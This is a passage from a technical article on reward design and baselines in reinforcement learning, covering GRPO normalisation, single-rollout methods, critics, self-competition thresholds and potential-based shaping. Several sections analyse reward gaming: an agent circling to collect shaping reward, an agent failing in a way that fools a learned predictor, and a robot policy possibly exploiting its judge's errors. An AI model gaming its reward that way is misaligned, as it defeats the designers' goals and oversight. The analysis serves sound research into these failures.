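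The division doubles the advantages of the evenly split group but triples those of the group with one success, so it gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. With large groups, a one-point gain in success rate on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time. For a single prompt, a correct answer still gets a higher advantage than a wrong one. But when an update helps some prompts and hurts others, the division affects whether the gains outweigh the losses, which no baseline does on average.

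*Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a difficulty bias and leaves the division out by default. So does a variant called Dr. GRPO. The effect can be much larger when scores are not just 0 or 1. Two attempts that score 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages of −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0 and 1. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard deviations of groups in simulated control tasks can differ by orders of magnitude, so the division can give great weight to groups that contain almost no information.

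### Groups that teach nothing

If all attempts in a group get the same score, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time on a prompt that the model solves half the time, but 43% of the time at a success rate of 10% and 92% at a success rate of 1%. Prompts that the model almost always solves have the same problem. In the GRPO run examined in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025), the share of attempts in groups with identical scores rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during training.

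One remedy is to keep generating responses until the group has at least one success and one failure. Xu and Ding calculate that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, where p is the success rate. That is 3 responses at a success rate of 50%, about 10 at 10% and about 100 at 1%.

Finer scores also make ties rarer. For programming problems, a designer can reward the share of tests that a program passes instead of requiring it to pass them all. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that this left far fewer groups without a signal but could produce a worse model than the all-or-nothing reward. Most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in one training set, the untrained model usually passed more than nine-tenths of the tests. A program could therefore beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests without getting closer to solving the problem. The researchers got better results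 by giving the hard tests more weight and keeping a separate reward for passing every test.

### When a common strategy outweighs a better one

Finer scores expose a second limit of group comparison. Suppose a model writes eight programs for planning delivery routes. One uses an excellent method and scores 10, five use the same mediocre method and score 7, and two score 0. The average is 5.625, so the excellent program has an advantage of 4.375 and each mediocre one has an advantage of 1.375. The five mediocre programs have a total advantage of 6.875, so the update puts more total weight on their method than on the excellent one.

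Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, call this frequency dominance. The policy gradient is designed to raise the average score, and the mediocre method does beat the average, so the arithmetic is correct. But a designer who wants the best route planner may prefer the model to learn from its one excellent attempt.

Their method, RiVER, ranks the programs on each test case. The best one gets 1, the other valid programs get between −0.5 and 0.5 according to rank, and programs that fail get −1. In the example, the five mediocre programs would get 0.1 each, or 0.5 in total, so the excellent one outweighs them. Lin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 12 contest tasks with no known best solution. RiVER raised its contest rating from 845 to 987, while training with GRPO on the raw scores raised it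 to 903. RiVER also raised accuracy on ordinary pass-or-fail programming tests by 2.4 percentage points on average, while training on the raw scores left it almost unchanged.

In RiVER, the agent's other attempts help set the reward itself, not only the baseline. The same program can earn 1 in a weak group and 0.1 in a strong one. The agent's other attempts also help set the reward through the performance thresholds in the next section.

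### One attempt per prompt

Group comparison also wastes time. A language model agent that runs programs and searches the web may finish one attempt in two minutes and another in eight, and the attempts can't be compared until the slowest one finishes. Several newer methods make only one attempt per prompt and get the baseline from elsewhere.

Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), Xu and Ding's method, keeps a running estimate of the success rate on each prompt. Suppose the record for a prompt amounts to 2 successes and 6 failures, an estimate of 0.25, and the model now solves it. The advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. SPO updates the record only after computing the advantage, because the new estimate includes the result being judged and using it would break the condition on baselines. To update the record, SPO shrinks the old counts, say by a tenth, to 1.8 and 5.4, then adds the success, for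 a new estimate of 2.8/8.2, or about 0.34. SPO shrinks the old counts more if the policy has changed more since it last tried the prompt.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with SPO and with GRPO and tested both versions on five sets of competition maths problems. When the models answered each problem 32 times and only the most common answer was scored, SPO got 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. The average accuracy of single answers was nearly identical, at 56.0% and 55.7%. In a simulation of waiting times, SPO collected a batch of attempts 4.35 times as fast as GRPO.

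SPO shifts the advantages so that they average zero over attempts, but the update averages over tokens. If a 900-token attempt has an advantage of −1 and a 100-token attempt has +1, the average is 0 over attempts but −0.8 over tokens. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) centres and scales the advantages over tokens instead, and reports that the model learns more efficiently than with SPO.

A running record can also become outdated as the agent changes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain average of the last eight scores on each prompt. The model trained this way got 79.8% on the AIME 2025 maths competition, about the same as before reinforcement learning, while the paper's own method, which uses a critic, reached 97.3%. Another test rewarded one writing style and then switched to another. An average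 of the last 128 rewards still reflected the old style for a while, so the model adapted more slowly than with a critic. These simple averages lack SPO's adjustable forgetting, so the results don't show how well SPO would have done.

*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the baseline for a prompt from the model's latest scores on the other prompts in the batch, rather than from its past scores. The baseline is a weighted average, with weights that depend on rough estimates of the prompts' difficulty. To get these estimates, the starting model attempts each prompt several times before training. On one test model, this baseline predicted success rates more accurately than averaging eight attempts at the prompt itself.

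Gong and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three versions of the policy update: GRPO and two variants of it, GPG and GSPO. These are the average accuracies on seven maths benchmarks:

| Update | Eight attempts, group mean | One attempt, no baseline | One attempt, batch average | One attempt, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 19.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| GPG | 49.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
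| GSPO | 50.2% | 45.8% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The "no baseline" column shows how much the noise can matter. Removing the baseline leaves the expected direction unchanged, yet training collapsed with GRPO and GPG. BASIS came close to the eight-attempt methods with half as many training steps and about half the training time, although that time excludes the attempts made beforehand. With GSPO, BASIS did worse than the much simpler batch average, which trained for twice as many steps.

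### Critics return

A critic for a language model is usually a second copy of the model that reads the response so far and predicts its final score. Each part of a response can then have its own advantage. Suppose a response scores 0 because of one faulty step. If the critic predicted 0.7 just before that step and 0.2 afterwards, the step has an advantage of −0.7 and the text after it has −0.2, whereas GRPO would penalise both equally.

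Critics fell out of favour after GRPO's success because they need a lot of memory and often predict badly, but several groups returned to them in 2026. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) traced some of the instability in training with critics to avoidable mistakes. For example, the critic could predict values outside the range of possible scores, such as 1.5 when the maximum was 1, and it learned partly from its own earlier predictions. Learning from its own predictions made its fit look almost perfect by the usual measure even while training remained unstable. Samuel's checkers program ran the same risk. Qi and colleagues addressed it by training the critic on the actual final scores. With these and other changes, a critic with one response per prompt matched or beat a group baseline with 16.

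Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. This doesn't violate the condition on baselines, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model writes. The critic must not see the rest of the response or its score. In all four experiments, a critic with extra information led to higher rewards than an ordinary one, and it beat the group mean wherever they compared the two. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid and could judge a move without solving the puzzle.

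Another method, TETHER, mixes the leave-one-out average with an ordinary critic. It starts with the average alone and shifts weight to the critic as the critic's predictions improve. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. Against the group mean, it won on two tasks, tied on one and lost on Sudoku. All of these experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters, and the runs with critics used extra computing power.

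Whether a critic is worth using seems to depend on how many attempts go into each update. Wei and colleagues compared critic-based methods with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On maths problems, the best critic-based method led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO matched or beat it at 1,024 and above. On longer command-line tasks, critics led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048, though each setting on these tasks had only one training run. GRPO gains more from larger batches because they average out noise but can't remove bias that comes from a critic's predictions.

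This helps to explain why other comparisons favour critics. Hou and colleagues, whose method helped train the open model GLM-5.2, used 128 attempts per update. Their model scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 with a critic and 93.5% with an improved GRPO. A critic can save computing power at that batch size. On the command-line tasks, Wei and colleagues' critic with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. But at 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched the critics with 18–29% less computing power.

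### Rescaling predictions or clipping rewards

Critics also have trouble with rewards of very different sizes. If a network has learned to predict returns near 10 and returns suddenly reach 10,000, its errors are huge, and the resulting updates can undo what it has learned. DeepMind's DQN agents avoided this with reward clipping, which counted any gain in score as +1 and any loss as −1. This changes nothing in Pong, where every point is already worth 1. But in Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, and clipping makes them worth the same, so the agent is no longer trained to maximize the game's score.

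PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, rescales the critic's targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. It tracks the average and spread of the returns that the critic has to predict. The network outputs a small number n, and the prediction is the spread times n plus the average. With an average of 100 and a spread of 50, an output of 0.4 gives a predicted return of 120. If the average later rises to 200 and the spread to 100, the same output would give a prediction of 240. To prevent this, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer at the same moment, so that the output becomes −0.8 and the prediction stays at 120.

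PopArt sets the scale from the agent's own results, but a ghost worth 1,600 points still counts 160 times as much as a pellet. When DeepMind trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, the one with clipped rewards ate pellets and ignored the ghosts, while the one with PopArt and unclipped rewards chased the ghosts and scored higher.

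## Rewarding improvement on past performance

Clipping changes a reward to suit the learning algorithm. A designer can also change the reward so that the agent earns a positive one only for doing better than before. SIBRE, the method from the earlier maze example, does this with a performance threshold.

### A threshold that follows the agent

Nath and colleagues change only the last reward of an episode, which becomes

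final reward = G − ρ

G is the undiscounted total of all the original rewards in the episode, including the last, and ρ (rho) is the threshold. After the episode, the threshold moves part of the way towards the new return:

ρ ← ρ + β(G − ρ)

The step size β (beta) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold is 4, β is 0.1 and an episode has a return of 6. The final reward is 6 − 4 = 2, and the new threshold is 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.2. If the next episode also returns 6, its final reward is 1.8. With each further return of 6, the final reward shrinks by a tenth, reaching about 0.24 after 20 repeats. A return of 4, which would have given a final reward of 0 at the start, would then give about −1.76.

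Nath and colleagues added SIBRE to existing algorithms and compared each one with its original version. They ran A2C, an actor-critic method, 10 times on DoorKey, a 6 × 6 grid where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They ran Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, 5 times on Pong. Both algorithms learned faster with SIBRE. On DoorKey, SIBRE still performed well with fixed step sizes from 0.001 to 0.9, and with a schedule that raised β in stages from 0.001 to 0.1. It also helped an agent trained on a 5 × 5 grid when it moved to an 8 × 8 one, because the agent kept its old threshold and so had a high threshold to beat from the start. The full paper includes more environments, among them the Atari games Freeway and Venture and a maze whose only reward comes at the end. The benchmarks are simple, the runs are few, and the results mostly concern how fast the agent learns.

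### What the convergence proof assumes

Nath and colleagues also claim a proof that SIBRE converges, in expectation, to the same policy as the original algorithm. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Hold the threshold fixed and train until the agent's value estimates settle.
2. A fixed threshold takes the same amount off every episode, so the best policy is still the best. The agent finds it and earns its return, G\*.
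3. Move the threshold part of the way towards G\*. It rises if it was too low and falls if it was too high.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches G\*.

In their experiments, Nath and colleagues skipped the first step. They updated the threshold after every episode without waiting for the estimates to settle, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested. This may not matter much when β is small, because the threshold barely moves between episodes.

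The second step has deeper problems. One is that a threshold takes the same amount off every episode only without discounting. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the threshold is 4, and two poor policies both earn a single reward of 2 at the end, one on the fifth step and the other on the twentieth. The original discounted returns are about 1.31 and 0.27, so the faster policy is better. SIBRE turns both final rewards into −2, which makes the returns −1.31 and −0.27. The agent now does better by dragging out a bad episode. (It would still prefer any policy that beats the threshold.)

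The final reward also depends on everything that happened in the episode, whereas convergence proofs for tabular Q-learning assume that it depends only on the current state and action, perhaps with some fixed randomness. Under SIBRE, two episodes can end with the same action in the same state and get different final rewards, and their average changes as the policy changes. The state would need to include the agent's score so far.

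### Step rewards that count twice

The most serious problem remains even without discounting. SIBRE keeps the rewards from the earlier steps and also includes them in G, so they count twice. If S is the total of the step rewards and E is the original final reward, then

original return = S + E

SIBRE return = S + (S + E − ρ) = 2S + E − ρ

This can change which policy is best:

| Policy | Step rewards | Final reward | Original return | SIBRE return, before subtracting ρ |
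|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +5 | 2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A is better by 0.5 in the original task, but B is better by 1.5 under SIBRE. The threshold can't correct this because it is subtracted equally from both. Waiting for the value estimates to settle would only make the agent more certain to choose B.

This is a calculation from the published formula, and nobody has reported an agent failing this way. In the full paper, Nath and colleagues assert that an improvement under SIBRE also improves the original reward, but they don't address the double counting.

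SIBRE reverses the order of two policies when the gain from the better ending is larger than the extra step penalties needed to reach it, but less than twice as large. Here, A's ending is worth 2.5 more than B's, and its step penalties are 2 higher. The order stays the same if all the reward comes at the end, or if the policies differ only in their step rewards or only in their endings. For example, the shortest route is still the best in a grid with a fixed prize and a fixed penalty per step, and a higher original score in a single game of Pong always means a higher SIBRE score. Such tasks therefore couldn't have revealed the problem. Using E − ρ instead of G − ρ as the final reward would remove the double counting, since the total would then be the original return minus the threshold.

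### Beating the last 250 results

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learns by playing itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. A packing problem has no opponent, so *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses the agent's own recent results as a substitute.

Their agent had to pack a set of items into the smallest possible box. They made the items by cutting up a square or a cube, so a perfect packing always existed. The raw score was the size of an ideal box divided by the size of the agent's box, measured by perimeter in two dimensions and surface area in three. A perfect packing scored 1. The algorithm stored the last 250 scores, set a threshold at a chosen percentile of them, and replaced each new score with

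- +1 if it was above the threshold, or perfect
- −1 if it was below the threshold
- +1 or −1 at random if it equalled the threshold without being perfect.

Breaking ties at random stops the agent from earning +1 every time it repeats its usual score. The rule also magnifies small differences in score. In two dimensions, the best imperfect packing scored 0.96, only 0.04 less than a perfect one. Once a quarter of recent packings are perfect, a threshold at the 75th percentile gives that imperfect packing −1 and a perfect one +1.

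Laterre and colleagues compared thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles with training on the raw score. With 10 items, all three thresholds led to better packings during training than the raw score did, and the 75th percentile worked best. At the 50th percentile, half of the recent results count as wins, including many mediocre ones. At the 90th, wins are so rare that the agent gets little guidance early on.

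The ranking changed when they tested the trained networks on new problems, without the tree search they had used in training. These are the mean scores in three dimensions:

| Training reward | 10 items | 20 items | 30 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.902 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.903 | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
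| 90th percentile | 0.871 | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.817 |

The 50th percentile generalized better to larger problems. In two dimensions it also had the best or joint best score at every size, but the differences were much smaller. The 75th percentile did worse than the raw score at every size in two dimensions (for example, 0.926 against 0.938 with 10 items). So the advantage over the raw score depends on both the task and the percentile.

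All of these problems had a perfect solution that the rule could detect. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies *Ranked Reward*'s rule to a pencil-and-paper puzzle, without the exception for perfect scores. An agent that always achieved the best possible result on this puzzle would always tie with its own past results, and its reward would be decided by a coin flip.

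### Hard problems and easy problems

A single threshold also treats all problems as equally hard. With a threshold of 0.85, a problem whose best possible solution scores 0.80 always brings −1, while a careless solution that scores 0.90 on an easy problem brings +1. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) points out that even an optimal solution can be punished this way. To make results comparable, Laterre and colleagues had the agent attempt the same problem several times with added randomness. This didn't help, but their packing problems varied little in difficulty.

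Another remedy is to keep a separate record for each problem. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) did this in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* for an agent that decides how strongly to compress each frame of a video. The agent should maximize video quality while keeping the bitrate, the amount of data per second, below a target. For each pair of video and target, the system tracks the agent's average quality and the average amount by which it exceeds the target. If the new result and the average both stay within the target, the agent gets +1 for quality above its average and −1 for quality below it. Otherwise it gets +1 for exceeding the target by less than its average and −1 for exceeding it by more.

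The more usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the quality score whenever the agent exceeds the target. Mandhane and colleagues tried this, but no single penalty weight suited all videos and targets. The win-or-loss reward required no such weight. The agent used 4.72% less data than the standard controller for the same quality, and it exceeded the target in about 20% of cases instead of 64%. A variant with a fixed exchange rate between quality and excess data saved 6.28%. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic.

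However, 20,000 training videos and five targets can require 100,000 separate records, and the agent has to encode each combination of video and target several times before its average is a useful baseline.

Pirnay and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation, in which an earlier copy of the policy attempts the same problem and its score becomes the threshold. On small factory-scheduling problems, this method's schedules were 17.8% longer than the best known ones, compared with 29.0% for ordinary training. But on larger scheduling problems they were 191.9% longer, compared with 27.5%. The method also did worse than ordinary training on routes through 100 cities, which were 44% longer than the shortest route, compared with 27%.

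A threshold that matches the problem's difficulty isn't always enough. Pirnay and colleagues suspected that a single number carries too little information about how to improve. In their own method, the agent compares its partial solution with the earlier policy's at each stage. Its routes through 100 cities were only 3.2% too long, and its schedules on the problems where the simple threshold had failed badly were 21.3% too long, with half as much search. These results suggest that competing with a past version of the policy can offer an advantage over an ordinary reward, a question left open by *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of similar tree-search methods.

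### A sure thing and a gamble

Even if every problem is equally hard, turning scores into wins and losses changes the goal. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the agent can learn one of two policies. One always scores 0.80. The other scores 0.95 in 40% of attempts and 0.40 in the rest, for a mean of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.62.

The steady policy has the higher mean score, but it never beats the threshold, so its average reward under Ranked Reward is −1. The gamble averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the agent learns to gamble. This happens because Ranked Reward maximizes the chance of beating the threshold and ignores the margin. SIBRE takes the margin into account. If the score is the only reward in the episode, it gives the steady policy an average of −0.05 and the gamble −0.23, so the steady policy ranks higher. Subtracting a baseline would also preserve this order, as the previous section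 showed.

The threshold depends on the agent's record, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Take a threshold at the 75th percentile:

- If all 250 recent results come from the steady policy, the threshold is 0.80. The steady policy always ties and averages 0, while the gamble would average −0.2. The agent stays steady.
- If they all come from the gamble, about 40% of them are 0.95, so the threshold is 0.95. The gamble now ties in 40% of attempts and loses the rest, for an average of −0.6. The steady policy would average −1, so the agent keeps gambling.

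Two agents with the same task and the same reward rule can therefore settle on opposite policies because their histories differ. At the 50th percentile this doesn't happen. A record full of gambles would put the threshold at 0.40, where the steady policy earns +1 and the gamble only 0.4 on average, so the agent would switch. (Whether an agent can gain by deliberately lowering its own threshold comes up later.)

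Whether the gamble is a failure depends on what the designer wants. A company that runs the packing program ten times and keeps the best result would prefer the gamble, because the chance of at least one 0.95 is over 99%, while a company that packs each lorry once would prefer the steady policy. In Ranked Reward, the percentile determines which policy training favours, and a designer could easily pick a percentile for training speed without noticing this effect.

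### Rank among recent games

Rank can also be useful in games with an opponent. AlphaZero normally gets the same reward for every win, so when it is far ahead it has no incentive to finish the game efficiently, and it occasionally fails to win because of slack moves. A designer could add a bonus for quick wins, but would have to decide how much to reward speed.

The method in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) needs only a ranking of outcomes. A quick win ranks above a slow one, any win above a draw, and a slow loss above a quick one. The reward for a game is the fraction of recent games with a worse outcome, so a win that is better than 70 of the last 100 results earns 0.7.

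As the agent improves, the same win earns a smaller reward, so a critic that predicts rewards would keep going out of date. Schmidt and colleagues instead train the network to predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and how many moves remain. The program then looks up the current reward for those outcomes. SIBRE doesn't do this, so its critic can go out of date when the threshold moves.

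The experiments used a small chess-like game in which two kings each try to reach the other's side of the board. The record of past performance covered the last 125 games, and after each round of training the agent played 18 games against a perfect player. Agents rewarded only for the result never learned to play perfectly, because they put up too little resistance in lost positions. A hand-specified reward that favoured quick wins worked well, but the test was scored with the same formula. The rank-based agent learned slowly at first because it had no record to compare with, then learned quickly without using that formula.

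Ranking outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. The agent can measure this by rewarding each outcome according to the share of its recent games that the outcome beats. Suppose its last 100 games contain 10 losses and 90 wins. A very slow win beats only the losses and earns 0.10, while a quick win that beats 90 games earns 0.90. If a quick loss earns 0, a risky move with a 20% chance of the quick win and an 80% chance of a quick loss is worth 0.18, so the agent should prefer it to a certain very slow win.

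Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus for cases like this, which widens the gap between losing and winning. With the setting they tested, the slow win in my example would be worth about 0.32 and the risky move 0.17, so the agent would take the win. But someone has to choose the size of the bonus, and the method was meant to avoid that kind of decision. In their experiment, the agent with the bonus learned faster at first but then plateaued for a while.

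### Rewarding a language model for a better draft

A language model can revise its answer to a problem, which makes its previous answer a natural bar. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, use this in a method called ExIT. The reward for a revision is

max(0, Δ/Δmax)

The reward for a revision is Δ/Δmax, where Δ is the change in score from the previous solution and Δmax is the largest improvement that was still possible. If a draft scores 0.6 out of 1 and the revision scores 0.8, the reward is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. First attempts keep their ordinary reward. The scores still come from an outside signal, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. Because both drafts address the same problem, an easy problem doesn't make an average revision look good.

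The formula gives a ruined draft the same reward as an unchanged one, which again favours gambling. From a draft that scores 0.6, a careful edit that always reaches 0.7 earns 0.25. A complete rewrite that reaches 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise earns 0.30 on average, although its mean score is only 0.3. This is harmless if a program keeps the better of the two drafts, but harmful if the revision replaces the original.

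ExIT stores earlier attempts and trains the model to revise them one step at a time, using GRPO. It favours starting points from which the results vary most, since these have the most to teach. Some prompts ask for a substantially different approach, and the full version gives extra weight to unusual solutions. Jiang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on new problems, letting them revise their answers repeatedly:

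| Training | Maths | Tool use | Machine-learning engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| GRPO | 18.7% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| With selected starting points | 18.8% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| With revisions as well | 19.6% | 75.5% | 47.8% |
| With different approaches as well | 20.1% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Full ExIT | 20.4% | 76.4% | 58.6% |

The full method beat GRPO in all three areas, but the table doesn't show how much the improvement reward contributed. A direct comparison would need a version that rewards revisions for their absolute quality, and the table doesn't include one. Adding revisions helped in maths, made almost no difference in tool use and coincided with a lower score in engineering, where results varied widely between the three training runs. The model learned to use revisions in maths, where 16 rounds added 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 after GRPO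 training. It improved this much even though its training had rarely gone beyond two rounds.

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a program, look for bugs and correct it, while automated tests score every version. The model earns reward when a revision raises the score and loses reward when it lowers the score. It also loses reward if the score stays the same, unless the program already passes every test. Later revisions carry more weight, and the model earns a separate reward if the final program passes every test. Another term rewards the difference between the final score and the first, which a poor first draft would also increase.

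The resulting 8-billion-parameter model solved 52.2% of problems on the LiveCodeBench programming test in a single attempt, 14.5 percentage points more than the model it started from. Letting it reflect and revise raised that score only to 54.1%, so most of the gain came from better first answers.

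## Turning predicted progress into reward

A threshold compares one complete attempt with earlier ones. An agent can also compare two moments within the same attempt. Suppose a network has learned from the agent's earlier attempts to predict the chance of success, and it gives four successive states 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. If each step earns the change in the prediction, the rewards are

+0.3, −0.1, +0.6

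The rewards add up to 0.8, the last prediction minus the first, because each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. The agent finds out at every step whether its prospects have improved, and it gains nothing by going back and forth. For example, moving from the 0.5 state to the 0.4 state and back earns −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.

### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their formula is

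F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ (phi) is a function that gives every state a number. The agent receives the original reward R plus F. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R alone.

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), because the potentials in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(first state) remains, and the agent can't change that during the episode. Klassen (2016) goes through the general proof in lecture slides of the same title. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. In this way it works like a baseline, and according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the advantages don't change.

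The theorem requires the shaping formula to use the same γ as the agent's return. If episodes end, the final state must have a potential of zero. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach the end. A later extension of the theorem allows the potential to change during training, so a designer can keep retraining the network that supplies it.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse: unless one knows more about the environment, any other kind of added reward may produce a worse policy in some tasks, though not necessarily in all.

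The ideal potential is the true value function. With it, the reward for each step in the earlier maze would equal the step's TD error, which is 0 in the right direction and −2 for a wrong turn. An agent that looked only one step ahead could then find the exit. A learned prediction of success is therefore a natural choice of potential.

### Paying only for increases

A designer who doesn't want to punish an agent for a temporary setback might replace the −0.1 in the example with 0. Each round trip between the 0.4 and 0.5 states then earns 0.1. Without discounting, there is no limit to the reward the agent can collect by repeating the trip.

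With discounting, whether the agent finishes or circles depends on γ. From the 0.4 state, finishing at once earns 0.6, while circling forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ²). Circling is worth about 0.53 at γ = 0.9, so the agent finishes, but about 1.03 at γ = 0.95, so it circles.

Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

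### When the prediction replaces the outcome

The example that added up to 0.8 doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either, because its final state has a potential of 1.0 instead of 0. To meet them, the designer would set that potential to 0 and keep a true outcome reward, say 1 for success. The last step would still earn 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, but the 1 would come from the task instead of the predictor.

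The difference shows up when the predictor is wrong. These are the undiscounted totals for an attempt that starts at a prediction of 0.2:

| Reward | Success, final prediction 1.0 | Failure, final prediction 1.0 | Failure, final prediction 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in prediction only | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Outcome reward added, final potential kept | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Outcome reward added, final potential set to 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

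Suppose the agent can either try honestly and succeed 40% of the time, or fail in a way that always fools the predictor. If the reward is only the change in prediction, honest attempts average 0.20 and fooling the predictor earns 0.80. Adding the outcome reward raises the honest average to 0.60, which is still less than 0.80. Honest attempts earn more only when the final potential is also set to zero, which gives them an average of 0.20, compared with −0.20 for fooling the predictor.

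If we drop the outcome reward but still set the final prediction to zero, every attempt earns −0.2 whatever happens, and the agent has nothing to learn from. The agent can therefore learn from a reward that consists entirely of predictions only if that reward violates the theorem's conditions, in which case the predictor defines the goal.

### Shaping with a bad predictor

As long as the true reward stays in place, the theorem holds for any potential, however inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tests this with simulated robot arms. The true reward was 1 for every time step that an object, such as a window or a microwave door, was in its goal position. A small vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compared pairs of images from the agent's attempts and picked the one closer to the goal. A second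 network turned these choices into a score for each state.

The researchers compared adding such a score directly to the true reward with using it as a potential. Adding it directly helped on two of five tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. Using it as a potential sped up learning on all five, even though the labels for one task were only 55% accurate, when always choosing the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time.

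They then replaced the vision-language model with an artificial labeller of known accuracy on a door-opening task. Even when every label was wrong, the agents learned to open the door and ended up outperforming agents without shaping, perhaps because the misleading rewards led to more exploration.

*Reward Shaping* mentions a result that helps explain this robustness: an agent can get the same benefits by adding the potential to its initial Q-learning estimates. A wrong potential therefore acts like a wrong first guess, which experience can correct. That can take a long time, though, and the theorem covers only which policies are best, not how quickly an agent will find one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that the speed depends on the agent's initial value estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can help.

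### Robots that predict how far they have left

A real robot often has no true reward to keep, because no sensor reports that a task is finished. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, let a prediction fill the gap. They started with a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters and trained it on recorded demonstrations to do two things: imitate the recorded actions, and predict how many time steps remained until the goal. They then froze one copy as the judge and let another copy practise. Each step earned

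reward = predicted steps to go before − predicted steps to go after

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the robot receives a reward of 3. If the robot drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 10 to 60, it receives a reward of −50. The judge also ended an attempt and counted it as a success once its prediction fell to a very small number.

This looks like potential-based shaping, with minus the predicted steps as the potential V. But the formula leaves out γ, and the agent discounts its rewards at γ = 0.9. Ghasemipour and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

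V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is shaping. The rest, a tenth of the predicted value, is the robot's actual objective, and it rewards the robot for spending time in states from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. This can work well if the judge is accurate, but the return contains no independent check of whether the robot succeeded.

In one set of experiments, robot arms pushed one coloured block to another on a table. About 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from 62–63% to 87–88%, while increasing the number of episodes of this task by only about 3%. One person looked after three or four robots, putting back fallen blocks and reshuffling the table, but did not label successes. The researchers also replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which had never appeared in the demonstrations and tended to spin when pushed off-centre.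 After about eight hours of practice with two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%.

The judge needed broad knowledge to do this. In simulation, judges that started from random weights gave little useful guidance when there were few demonstrations. A judge also can't reward progress that the cameras don't capture. In a simulated task where a robot had to push a peg fully into a socket, the cameras didn't show whether the peg had reached the end, so the researchers added a small reward from the simulator's success check.

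Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success rates could peak and then fall if training continued. They describe this as over-optimizing the shaped reward but do not determine the cause. A policy that had begun to exploit the judge's errors would produce the same pattern. The demonstrations contained few of the failures that robots run into while practising, so one remedy they propose is to train the judge on labelled robot attempts as well.

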